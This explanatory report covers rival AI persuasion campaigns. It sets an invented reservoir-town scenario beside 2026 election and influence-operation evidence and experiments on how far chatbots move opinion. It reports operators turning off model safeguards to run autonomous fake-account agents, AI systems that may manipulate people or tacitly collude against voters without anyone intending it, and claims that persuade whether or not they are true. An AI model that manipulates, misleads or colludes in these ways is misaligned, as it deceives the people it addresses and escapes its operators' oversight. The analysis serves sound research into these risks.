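# Competing AI persuasion campaigns: how they interact, how coordination fails, and who could control them

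## What does it mean for AI campaigns to work at cross purposes?

AI campaigns work at cross purposes when several organisations use AI systems to persuade the same people and one organisation's success sets another back. The organisations may be companies, political parties, charities or governments. They need not share a plan or even know about each other.

Since long before AI, votes, investments and donations have gone to whichever side persuaded the people who decide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments pitting AI systems against expert human persuaders, raises the possibility that these contests will come to depend on access to the most capable AI, so that a campaign with the better system beats a rival with the better case. A different situation from one side having this advantage arises when every side has a capable system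 and they all try to persuade the same people in the same weeks.

### The reservoir town

An invented town of 50,000 residents will soon vote on whether to build a reservoir in the valley above it. Four organisations want something from the vote, and each is using a persuasion system on the residents. A persuasion system is an AI system with the goal of changing what people or other AI systems believe or do. The organisation that sets the goal and runs the system is its operator. The operator's whole organised effort, whether it uses one system or five hundred, is a campaign.

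| Operator | What it wants | The line its system takes |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | A yes vote | Without a reservoir the taps will run dry in the next drought |
| Farmers' group | A no vote, because the water would cover grazing land | The town already has plenty of water |
| Environmental charity | A no vote, because the valley holds a rare wetland | Droughts are getting worse, so the town should save water instead of building |
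| Foreign state | Residents who distrust the result, whichever way it goes | Someone has rigged the vote |

Each system contains a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. The developer, the company or group that trained the model, probably has no interest in the reservoir. That interest comes from the operator, which writes standing instructions telling the model which side to take and connects it to a platform, such as a messaging app, where it can reach residents.

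Once the conversations start, a resident who says she worries about her water bill gets an answer about bills, while her neighbour, who fishes, gets one about river levels. Both answers come from the same system and support the same vote. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study covering the US and the UK, used a description of roughly this experience, in which a campaign chatbot contacts you about an issue on which the campaign disagrees with you and fits its arguments to the views and concerns you mention.

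Bengio and colleagues reserve the term AI agent for a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that only replies is fairly limited by comparison. The charity's system would count as an agent if it could work overnight, without staff involvement, to read the planning documents, write twenty versions of a message, test them on a few hundred residents and send the most effective one to the rest.

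### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines persuasion as any influence through communication that does not rely on force or coercion. This includes rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority. The glossary defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

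*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. It defines rational persuasion as having open goals and offering facts and reasons that the target can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses the target's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The study distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts people's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

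*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws the distinction differently, treating persuasion and manipulation as overlapping and putting more weight on covertness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Much of the difficulty in defining manipulation concerns covertness. If manipulation has to be hidden, guilt trips and nagging don't qualify, because the target can hardly fail to notice them, yet people commonly call both manipulative. Suppose the charity's system asks a father what he will tell his children when the wetland is under water. The appeal is open, but whether it is a fair moral reminder or a guilt trip depends on how much the wetland really matters, which is part of what the town is arguing about.

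Framing is just as awkward. In the encyclopedia's example, a surgeon's patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. In the town, the water company's system might say that the reservoir will leave nine farms in ten untouched, while the farmers' system says that it will destroy one in ten. Both statements are true. Someone could defend the company's choice of frame as innocent because it had to frame the number somehow. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a passenger on a packed subway car who can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The shove is still deliberate.

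Experiments have not solved this problem. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In another they gave it only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. They could count the manipulative cues in each conversation, but when participants changed their minds, they called the result "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary argument might have contributed. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success, so counting them in the reservoir campaigns would not show which campaign was winning.

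*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no consensus on how definitions of manipulation should combine incentives, intent, covertness and harm, nor does it rule out that AI systems could learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. The charity, for example, might be horrified by what its own system writes. As Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to, so it would almost certainly not cover a loaded statistic about farms. "Persuasion" is therefore the safer general word, and "manipulation" is best kept for cases where somebody has identified the trick being used.

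An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert and often run by a state, to shift opinion in a target population. The standard example from before generative AI is the Russian Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that one percent of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but adds that the agency also aimed to spread distrust. In the town, the foreign state is running an influence operation. The water company is not if its chatbot identifies itself honestly, but it would start to be if it spoke through a few hundred invented residents.

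### Four conditions

The town is a case of uncoordinated AI campaigns at cross purposes because several persuasion systems are active, separate operators run them, they share an audience, and their goals cannot all be achieved. If any one of these conditions were missing, the town would have a different problem.

If the water company's system were the only one in town, the question would just be how far one system can persuade one person. Much of the experimental work is about this case. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, every participant who talked to the model heard one system argue for one side, with no rival system arguing the other. Such results are good evidence about the effect of each reservoir campaign on its own, but much weaker evidence about the effect on a resident who hears from all four.

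If a single operator ran all the systems, they would form what Schroeder and colleagues call a malicious AI swarm, a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memory that coordinate toward shared objectives, adapt in real time and need little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of such swarms as still emerging. A swarm is dangerous because a thousand apparently independent neighbours all follow one plan, whereas the danger in the reservoir town comes from the lack of a common plan. A swarm also has, at least in principle, one responsible party whom investigators could identify and stop. The foreign state might well use a swarm against the town, but that swarm would be only one of the four campaigns.

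The third condition, a shared audience, is a matter of degree. Suppose each campaign reaches a random half of the residents, independently of the others. Each resident then has a 1 in 16 chance of hearing from all four campaigns, and the same chance of hearing from none, which makes about 3,100 people in each group. Another 12,500, a quarter of the town, hear from only one campaign, and roughly 34,400 hear from two or more. Real targeting would not be random and could easily leave more people hearing only one side, because the farmers' system, for example, would target households that already sympathise with farmers. If the audiences did not overlap at all, the campaigns' effects would combine only in the vote count.

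The fourth condition concerns the operators' goals. If the town's water became contaminated and the company, the farmers and the charity all told residents to boil it, they might still get in each other's way, for example by recommending different boiling times, but none of them would have a reason to undermine the others. The condition does not require every pair of operators to be opponents. The farmers and the charity both want a no vote but disagree about nearly everything else, and that mixture of shared and conflicting interests is probably more typical of real campaigns than pure opposition.

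### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most useful vocabulary for what can go wrong between such systems comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report separates three failure modes according to whether the agents have the same goals and whether their cooperation is desirable. It also lists seven risk factors, such as private information and feedback loops, that make the failures more likely.

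**Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal and still fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues count a goal as shared only if the agents succeed or fail together, as members of a team do, so two rivals for the same prize don't share one. They allow that the failure can also occur when interests overlap a great deal without being identical, as those of the farmers and the charity do on polling day. The farmers' system tells a resident on Monday that the town has plenty of water. On Tuesday the charity's system tells her that droughts are getting worse and everyone must cut back. Either message alone might have persuaded her to vote no. Having heard both, she concludes that the no side doesn't know what it is talking about, and she votes yes.

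**Conflict** is the failure of agents with different goals to reach an outcome that all of them would prefer. Technically, an outcome counts as conflict if it is off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can do better without another doing worse. This definition excludes some contests that most people would call conflict. If the only thing at stake is the vote, every vote that moves from no to yes helps the company exactly as much as it hurts the farmers. No joint improvement is possible, so the contest counts only as competition.

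Conflict requires something that both sides can lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company and the farmers can each message residents weekly for £20,000 or daily for £100,000. If only one side messages daily, it gains three points of the vote, which either operator would value at more than the extra £80,000. Daily messaging is then the better choice for each operator, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, the gains cancel and the vote comes out as it would have with weekly messages. The operators have spent an extra £160,000 between them, and residents have started muting unknown numbers. This happens even though each AI system has served its operator faithfully. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that aligning AI agents with their principals (the people or groups they act for) does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

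AI might also make such races easier to escape. Hammond and colleagues mention AI systems that search for compromises, monitor agreements or mediate. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a wiki page from 2024, notes that better information about who is ahead can reduce racing. The foreign state is harder to accommodate because it prefers a town where nobody trusts any message, so a return to weekly messages would leave it worse off. If its preferences count alongside everyone else's, the daily messages may no longer qualify as conflict. The definition depends on whose losses are counted, and in this case it seems right to exclude the state's.

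**Collusion** has no universal definition, but Hammond and colleagues say it generally means secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, with price-fixing as the classic case. It can be explicit, when the parties communicate, or tacit, when they don't. It may be hard to say that simple AI systems intend to collude, and systems can come to collude because it is advantageous, even if no developer wanted them to.

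Suppose the company's pipes leak a fifth of the town's water, and slurry from the farms pollutes the river. Whenever the farmers' system sends messages about the leaks, the company's system responds with messages about the slurry, and both sides lose support. After some weeks, both systems drop the two subjects because messages about other things do better. Neither operator asked for this, and the systems never communicated with each other. The residents vote without hearing about the leaks or the slurry, which they would have heard about if the two sides had competed openly.

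An agreement between the company and the farmers to send fewer messages would also be cooperation between rivals, and it would fix the waste described above. Whether the agreement is a remedy or collusion depends on what the residents lose by it, and an outsider could find it hard to tell which it is from the message logs.

All of these examples are invented. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the publication, that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged, though that judgement is now twenty months old. The town example leaves three questions to answer.

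Bengio and colleagues suggest that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the impact of any one source. If so, four campaigns might influence the residents less than one would. They might also leave residents confused or unwilling to believe anybody.

All three failure modes between campaigns are possible, but it takes evidence to say which ones AI systems actually show, and how often.

Each operator can switch off its own system if it notices in time that it should. A developer could cut off two campaigns at once if both rented its model. But the foreign state may be using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, in which case nobody in the town could switch it off.

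## Are rival AI campaigns already reaching the same people?

Rival campaigns already use AI on the same platforms and in the same elections, so some people have almost certainly encountered both sides, though nobody seems to have counted them. The term "AI campaign" covers several uses of AI, and the strength of the evidence varies among them. There is plenty of evidence for images and text that staff produce with a generator, a decent amount for chatbots that exchange texts with voters, and little for programs that open and run social media accounts by themselves.

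### Content made with AI

Most of the figures come from the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. By early October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 220 campaign ads with AI-generated content. Campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million airing them, the Hindustan Times reported. By the last weekend before the vote, the count was close to 300 ads and spending had risen to over $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Standard (2026) said the October figure was "almost certainly" low because AI is hard to detect in an ad.

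NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported after the vote that more than 90% of the money behind the ads supported Republicans. That leaves less than $19 million for everybody else. In Michigan's Senate race, which Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won, an ad from his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, showed him inside a Trojan horse with a banner denying that it was communism.

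The ads may not have swayed voters, but NHPR's evidence for this is mostly the opinions of strategists and the recollections of a few voters. A programmer in Dallas remembered only thinking that the ads were clearly fake. Election results don't show whether the ads worked either. In Texas, Ken Paxton won the Republican Senate primary after an ad supporting him showed his rival dancing with a Democrat. His campaign and supporters also made several deepfakes about the Democrat James Talarico, who beat him in November. Those results could suggest that the ads worked in the primary but not in the general election. But polls had predicted a Democratic win nationally, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads.

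AI accounts on social media post both for and against President Trump. The Straits Times' *Fervent and fake* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes invented young women in swimsuits or military fatigues who praise him on TikTok and Instagram. US media have found hundreds of such accounts, and one invented soldier had nearly a million followers before Instagram suspended her account. These influencers compete for attention with anti-Trump AI accounts, including a Facebook page that shows the president riding a tricycle down a rubbish-strewn street.

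This looks a lot like the reservoir town, but it isn't clear who runs the accounts or whether they belong to an organised effort. Daniel Schiff, who helps to track them at Purdue University, told AFP that many use politics to make money. Someone who uses an account to sell Trump-themed artwork for up to $500 needs customers more than votes, and could run a page on each side without a conflict of interest.

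State-linked operators also draft with AI. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company. The team worked for provincial governments and produced short English-language content for American audiences, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Every covert influence network whose removal Meta describes in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had used generative AI in some form, if only for profile photos. We can therefore now learn little about a campaign just from knowing that it uses AI.

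### Chatbots that text voters

A chatbot that texts voters is much closer to the systems in the reservoir town. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how vendors set one up for the midterms. The campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and the vendor Convos.ai says its chatbot will discuss only that material. The chatbot texts each voter first and talks with anyone who replies. At Vector Political, a Democratic firm, another bot checks the answers for errors. Convos.ai's system also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The campaign uses these scores to decide whom to contact again. Most states do not require a campaign to tell voters they are texting with AI.

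Vector reports sending over 3 million texts and having over 35,000 conversations, or a little more than one conversation per hundred texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, got a similar rate. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, conversed with the chatbot. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. These numbers come from a firm that sells the service, and they count conversations, some of which were meant mainly to find out what voters cared about.

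Michigan's Senate race is probably the clearest American case of rival AI campaigns aimed at the same electorate. While Rogers was running AI-generated ads against El-Sayed, El-Sayed paid $170,000 to Daisychain, a company whose AI platform holds personalised text conversations with voters, according to the Hindustan Times. Only El-Sayed's campaign is known to have had a system that could reply to voters.

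There seems to be no reporting so far of a race in which both candidates sent chatbots to the same voters. If this had happened in Parsi's district, the overlap could have been tiny. Suppose a rival had texted the same 23,000 people and also got 400 conversations, and that answering one chatbot didn't affect a voter's chance of answering the other. Only about seven people would have talked to both. The real number would probably be higher, because people who enjoy texting with one political chatbot may well answer another, but it could not exceed 400. For now, a voter is far more likely to see an AI-generated ad from one side and ignore a text from the other than to talk to chatbots from both.

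### Agents that run accounts

In September 2026, the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had downloaded Chinese open-weight models and built agents from them. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. The campaigns were crude, but US officials, who spoke anonymously, said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating what they posted.

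The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* reports that states backed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns, while private companies ran the Israeli ones. One of these companies, IntelEye, had some accounts that supported Prime Minister Netanyahu and others that opposed him, and it called them a research experiment.

The Iranian campaign worried officials most and has the best public numbers. According to The Times of Israel, it had some 80,000 followers and was the campaign Axios had covered in August. Meta's account only partly matches the Times'. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers on Instagram. The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, posted memes with anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Meta says that some of the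 content was AI-generated, but that human operators managed the accounts, and its description of the campaign doesn't mention agents. In the same report, Meta writes that it has not yet seen threat actors deploy agents "extensively at scale".

Both accounts could be true. The hundreds of agents may have worked mostly on X and TikTok, where Meta can't see them, or the officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or left out. A few crude trials would also be consistent with Meta's "not yet". But the 80,000 followers don't show that autonomous agents won people over. Meta documents 35 accounts that posted popular memes and hid their Iranian origin. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". None of the politicians or news outlets that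 the operators approached agreed to collaborate.

There is also some evidence against a general move to agents. *More sophistication, less slop*, a Two Six Technologies study of Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X, found that the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country from 2024 to 2026, while the volume of posts fell by half. The company concludes that these operators are reusing old accounts rather than widely using agents to create new ones, either because they lack the skills or because X's defences are good enough. The study covers only one platform and leaves out Iran.

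After the midterms, CNA reported that foreign campaigns had struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, targeted the US, Israel and the coming French elections in early October with more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that other attempts may have gone unnoticed.

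The Iranian accounts attacked Republicans, while a Russian network was probably behind fake videos accusing Talarico, a Democrat, of sex crimes. It is unknown whether anyone saw both. The Iranian accounts were active in the first half of the year, so the two efforts may not have run in the same months.

### Opposing networks in the same countries

The war in Ukraine provides a clearer example of state-related campaigns with opposing aims. Meta's August report includes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that argued for supporting Ukraine's military and warned of Russian influence in the EU. The company traced it to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria but did not link it to the Ukrainian government. The network used large language models to write articles for invented local news sites and mixed its political messages in with them. Several Russian networks targeted some of the same countries.

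| Network | Where its audience was | What it promoted | Reported followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | US, Ukraine, Moldova, France and six other European countries | Support for Ukraine's military | 500 on Instagram |
| Social Design Agency, a Russian company | EU and Ukraine | War fatigue and distrust of President Zelenskyy | 1,300 on Facebook |
| ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation | Moldova, Ukraine, US and several African countries | Russian interests, partly through slanted opinion surveys | 8,000 on Facebook, 900 on Instagram |
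| Fake think tank run from Russia | Western countries, mainly France | The idea that European governments lack real sovereignty | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram |
| Russians, some previously suspected of Internet Research Agency ties | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | Criticism of the Ukrainian and Moldovan governments, among other causes | 64,600 on Facebook |

According to Meta, all five campaigns used generative AI, so this is a documented case of opposed AI-assisted campaigns on the same platforms and in the same countries. However, they had hardly any audience. The pro-Ukrainian network's 500 Instagram followers were spread over ten countries, and even the largest Russian following covered places as far apart as Libya and Moldova. Follower counts are an imperfect measure, since ads can reach people who don't follow the accounts and fake accounts can inflate the count,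 but few people are likely to have followed both sides.

### France and Russia in the Central African Republic

The best record of two influence operations noticing and fighting each other predates current AI systems. On 15 December 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed networks competing to influence opinion in the Central African Republic. It linked one to individuals associated with the French military, though not to the French government or the military itself, and the other to people connected with Yevgeniy Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. Facebook had shared the accounts in advance with Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat* reconstructs what the two sides did. The only reported use of AI was to generate some profile pictures on the French side.

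The French operation began in the first half of 2019 with posts about French and European help for the country. On 30 October Facebook exposed and removed an earlier set of Prigozhin's networks in Africa, and the French operators changed course within weeks. They released a video mocking a Russian who pays for a news article, and used a fake account to run a new Facebook group against fake news. Between January and March 2020 the Russian side created over 40 accounts and pages. Graphika thinks this was probably an attempt to rebuild after the removals rather than a response to the French.

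At first both sides posted into the same Facebook groups about Central African politics. Then they began to answer each other. A French persona called Martin Kossipé looked up the source of a Russian account's profile picture and denounced the account. A Russian persona similarly investigated another user's post, but left Cyrillic text visible in the screenshot. Both sides also accused people who seem to have had no connection to either operation, and the Russian accounts repeatedly attacked a local publication, Corbeau News, as fake.

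Later in 2020 the French and Russian accounts started to share each other's posts, and at least four French accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian ones. In May a Russian persona claimed that Kossipé had tried to recruit him to write anti-Russian articles. Graphika could not establish whether this had happened or, if it had, whether the French operators knew whom they were writing to. It did find that the two operations grew more alike the longer they fought, using the same insults, false accusations and doctored evidence. However, the Russians campaigned for President Touadéra's re-election, while the French stayed away from electoral politics.

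Almost nobody engaged with either side's posts in the shared groups, where a post typically got one like or none. The most popular French page or group about the country, the one against fake news, had 34 members. The Russians had a larger audience on their own page devoted to Touadéra, which had 50,000 followers. Posts there usually drew 100 to 300 reactions, but one that they paid to promote drew about 3,600.

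The Russian effort in the region has since started using AI. The French agency Viginum says Moscow probably directed a covert operation that aimed AI-generated content at French-speaking Africans, according to The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa*. Meta also removed a network in France and Spain that was probably working for Russians. Its Facebook pages had about 184,200 followers across France and seven African countries. Meta's report doesn't describe a French operation countering it this time.

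### Has anyone measured the overlap?

The closest evidence of a shared audience is Graphika's work on the Central African Republic. Its map of page likes places accounts from both operations around the same pages, and its screenshots include posts by both in the same groups. This shows that they sought the same audience, but not which group members read either side's posts, let alone both. Meta reports each network's followers separately. It could presumably compare the follower lists before removing the accounts, but no such comparison appears to be public. There also seems to be no published count of Michigan voters who both saw Rogers' AI ads and texted with El-Sayed's chatbot.

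There is a decent argument that rival campaigns' audiences overlap little. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post-election assessment from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that misinformation is a small share of online content and sits mostly in communities already inclined to believe it. If so, opposing covert networks would mostly reach different people. The argument is weaker for election campaigns, which have a reason to pursue undecided voters, and both candidates in a Senate race compete for voters in the same state. Some people in Michigan have very likely encountered AI content from both candidates.

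Three of the four conditions in the reservoir town example (several systems, separate operators and incompatible goals) have been documented together, both in Michigan and among the opposing networks campaigning over Ukraine. The fourth, a shared audience, has been documented only at the level of an electorate, country or Facebook group. There appears to be no public record of two chatbots, or two sets of autonomous agents, trying to persuade the same identified people for opposite sides. Finding such people would require social media companies' data on who saw what. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that researchers' dependence on the companies to share this data is "problematic". Private messaging apps are even harder to study.

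## How far can one AI system move opinion?

An AI system can raise people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale in a paid text conversation lasting about 15 minutes. No group of humans has matched that under the same conditions. But most of the effect disappears within a year, and a real campaign would have trouble getting many voters into such a conversation.

The 13-point figure comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data.

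### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the average change in agreement among people who talked to a persuader minus the average change in the control group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

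| Persuader | Who they were | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | The best 87 from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better from major international competitions | 8.3 |
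| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | About 13 |

The experts had an incentive to persuade, since the top performer in each group won £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they improved so little afterwards that it could have been chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

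For the fourth experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to get participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is fairly painless, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could sign people up for a monthly payment. The chat software also blocked copying and pasting, so a canvasser with a well-tested pitch had to type it out each time.

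### Claim density

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI averaged about 37 claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (with claims on a log scale, so going from 10 to 20 counts the same as going from 20 to 40). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not detect a difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

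The data don't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little persuasion, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In that case, the water company's system could win over a resident of the reservoir town who had barely read its messages.

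Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, less than the number of all claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

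Some evidence counts against a simple rule that more facts persuade more. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues: the minimum wage and college tuition for undocumented immigrants. They told the models either just to persuade or to persuade with information. The table gives the results of their second experiment, from November 2025, in which each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. The numbers are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they can't be compared directly with the 13 points above. Someone who moves from slightly against to slightly in favour counts fully towards these increases but barely moves on a 100-point scale.

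| Model | Told just to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The margins of error are wide, but the instruction that helped Claude and Grok seems to have nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Chen and colleagues then had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers made no detectable difference. Urging the participant to do something, such as sign a petition, had the strongest link with persuasion, though a chatbot may well suggest a petition only to someone who is already changing their mind. The ratings measure how prominent the evidence was rather than the number of claims, so both studies could be right. Still, the link between claim density and persuasion found in the British experiments probably doesn't hold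 for every model.

It is also unclear how much a system gains by tailoring its arguments to each person. The angler in the reservoir town might find an answer about bills just as persuasive as one about river levels. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Akbulut and colleagues describe the wider research on personalisation as conflicting.

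### Ads and candidates

Chatbots beat ordinary campaign ads in some experiments but not others. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for a chatbot over a human advocate on video or over real ads. In the first experiment of the 2026 comparison, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points and an ad raised it by 13.5. Better models are probably part of the reason the results differ. But the newer chatbots also had different instructions and wrote more than twice as much, with a median of 614 words per conversation against 281 in the earlier comparison with ads.

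Opinions about famous politicians are harder to shift than opinions about tuition fees. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The US conversations lasted about six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

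Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, while Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. The shift towards Harris was four times the effect of video ads from 2016 and 2020, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, though that comparison relies on older experiments with different participants. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opponents by about ten points.

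A four-point shift in opinion can mean very little. In the peer review file for David Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee commenting on an earlier draft pointed out that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded nothing of substance, and asked how many people had switched sides. Rand, a senior author, later told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In the US it was one in 25, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

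The largest effect comes from a related study of almost 77,000 people in the UK, which Rand also worked on. The researchers trained models to persuade and told them to pack in facts, which also made them less accurate. The most persuasive model moved opponents by 25 points, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A campaign could presumably use the same methods and move opinion by more than 13 points.

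### How long it lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

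Much of the loss seems to come early. About a third of the effect remained after a month in the American candidate experiment, and about half remained in the large British study. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a 13-percentage-point increase in support for the tuition policy shrank to about 5 points after five weeks.

The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that at least some of the change in opinion was real, because people who had only been trying to please the researchers would probably not still lean the same way months later. For a campaign, the decay mostly affects timing. If the water company's system talks to a resident ten months before the reservoir vote, the effect will probably have shrunk to a couple of points by then, but most of the 13 will remain if it talks to her on the last weekend.

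### Getting people to talk

All of these experiments skip the hardest part of a campaign, which is getting voters to take in the message. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to sit through the message. Outside a study, the same person might ignore the message or stop after one reply.

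To see what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot about politics, the team ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting them to do so. One version, which offered a dollar for taking part, reached 8,253 users, of whom 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even those 73 were less willing to engage than the paid survey participants.

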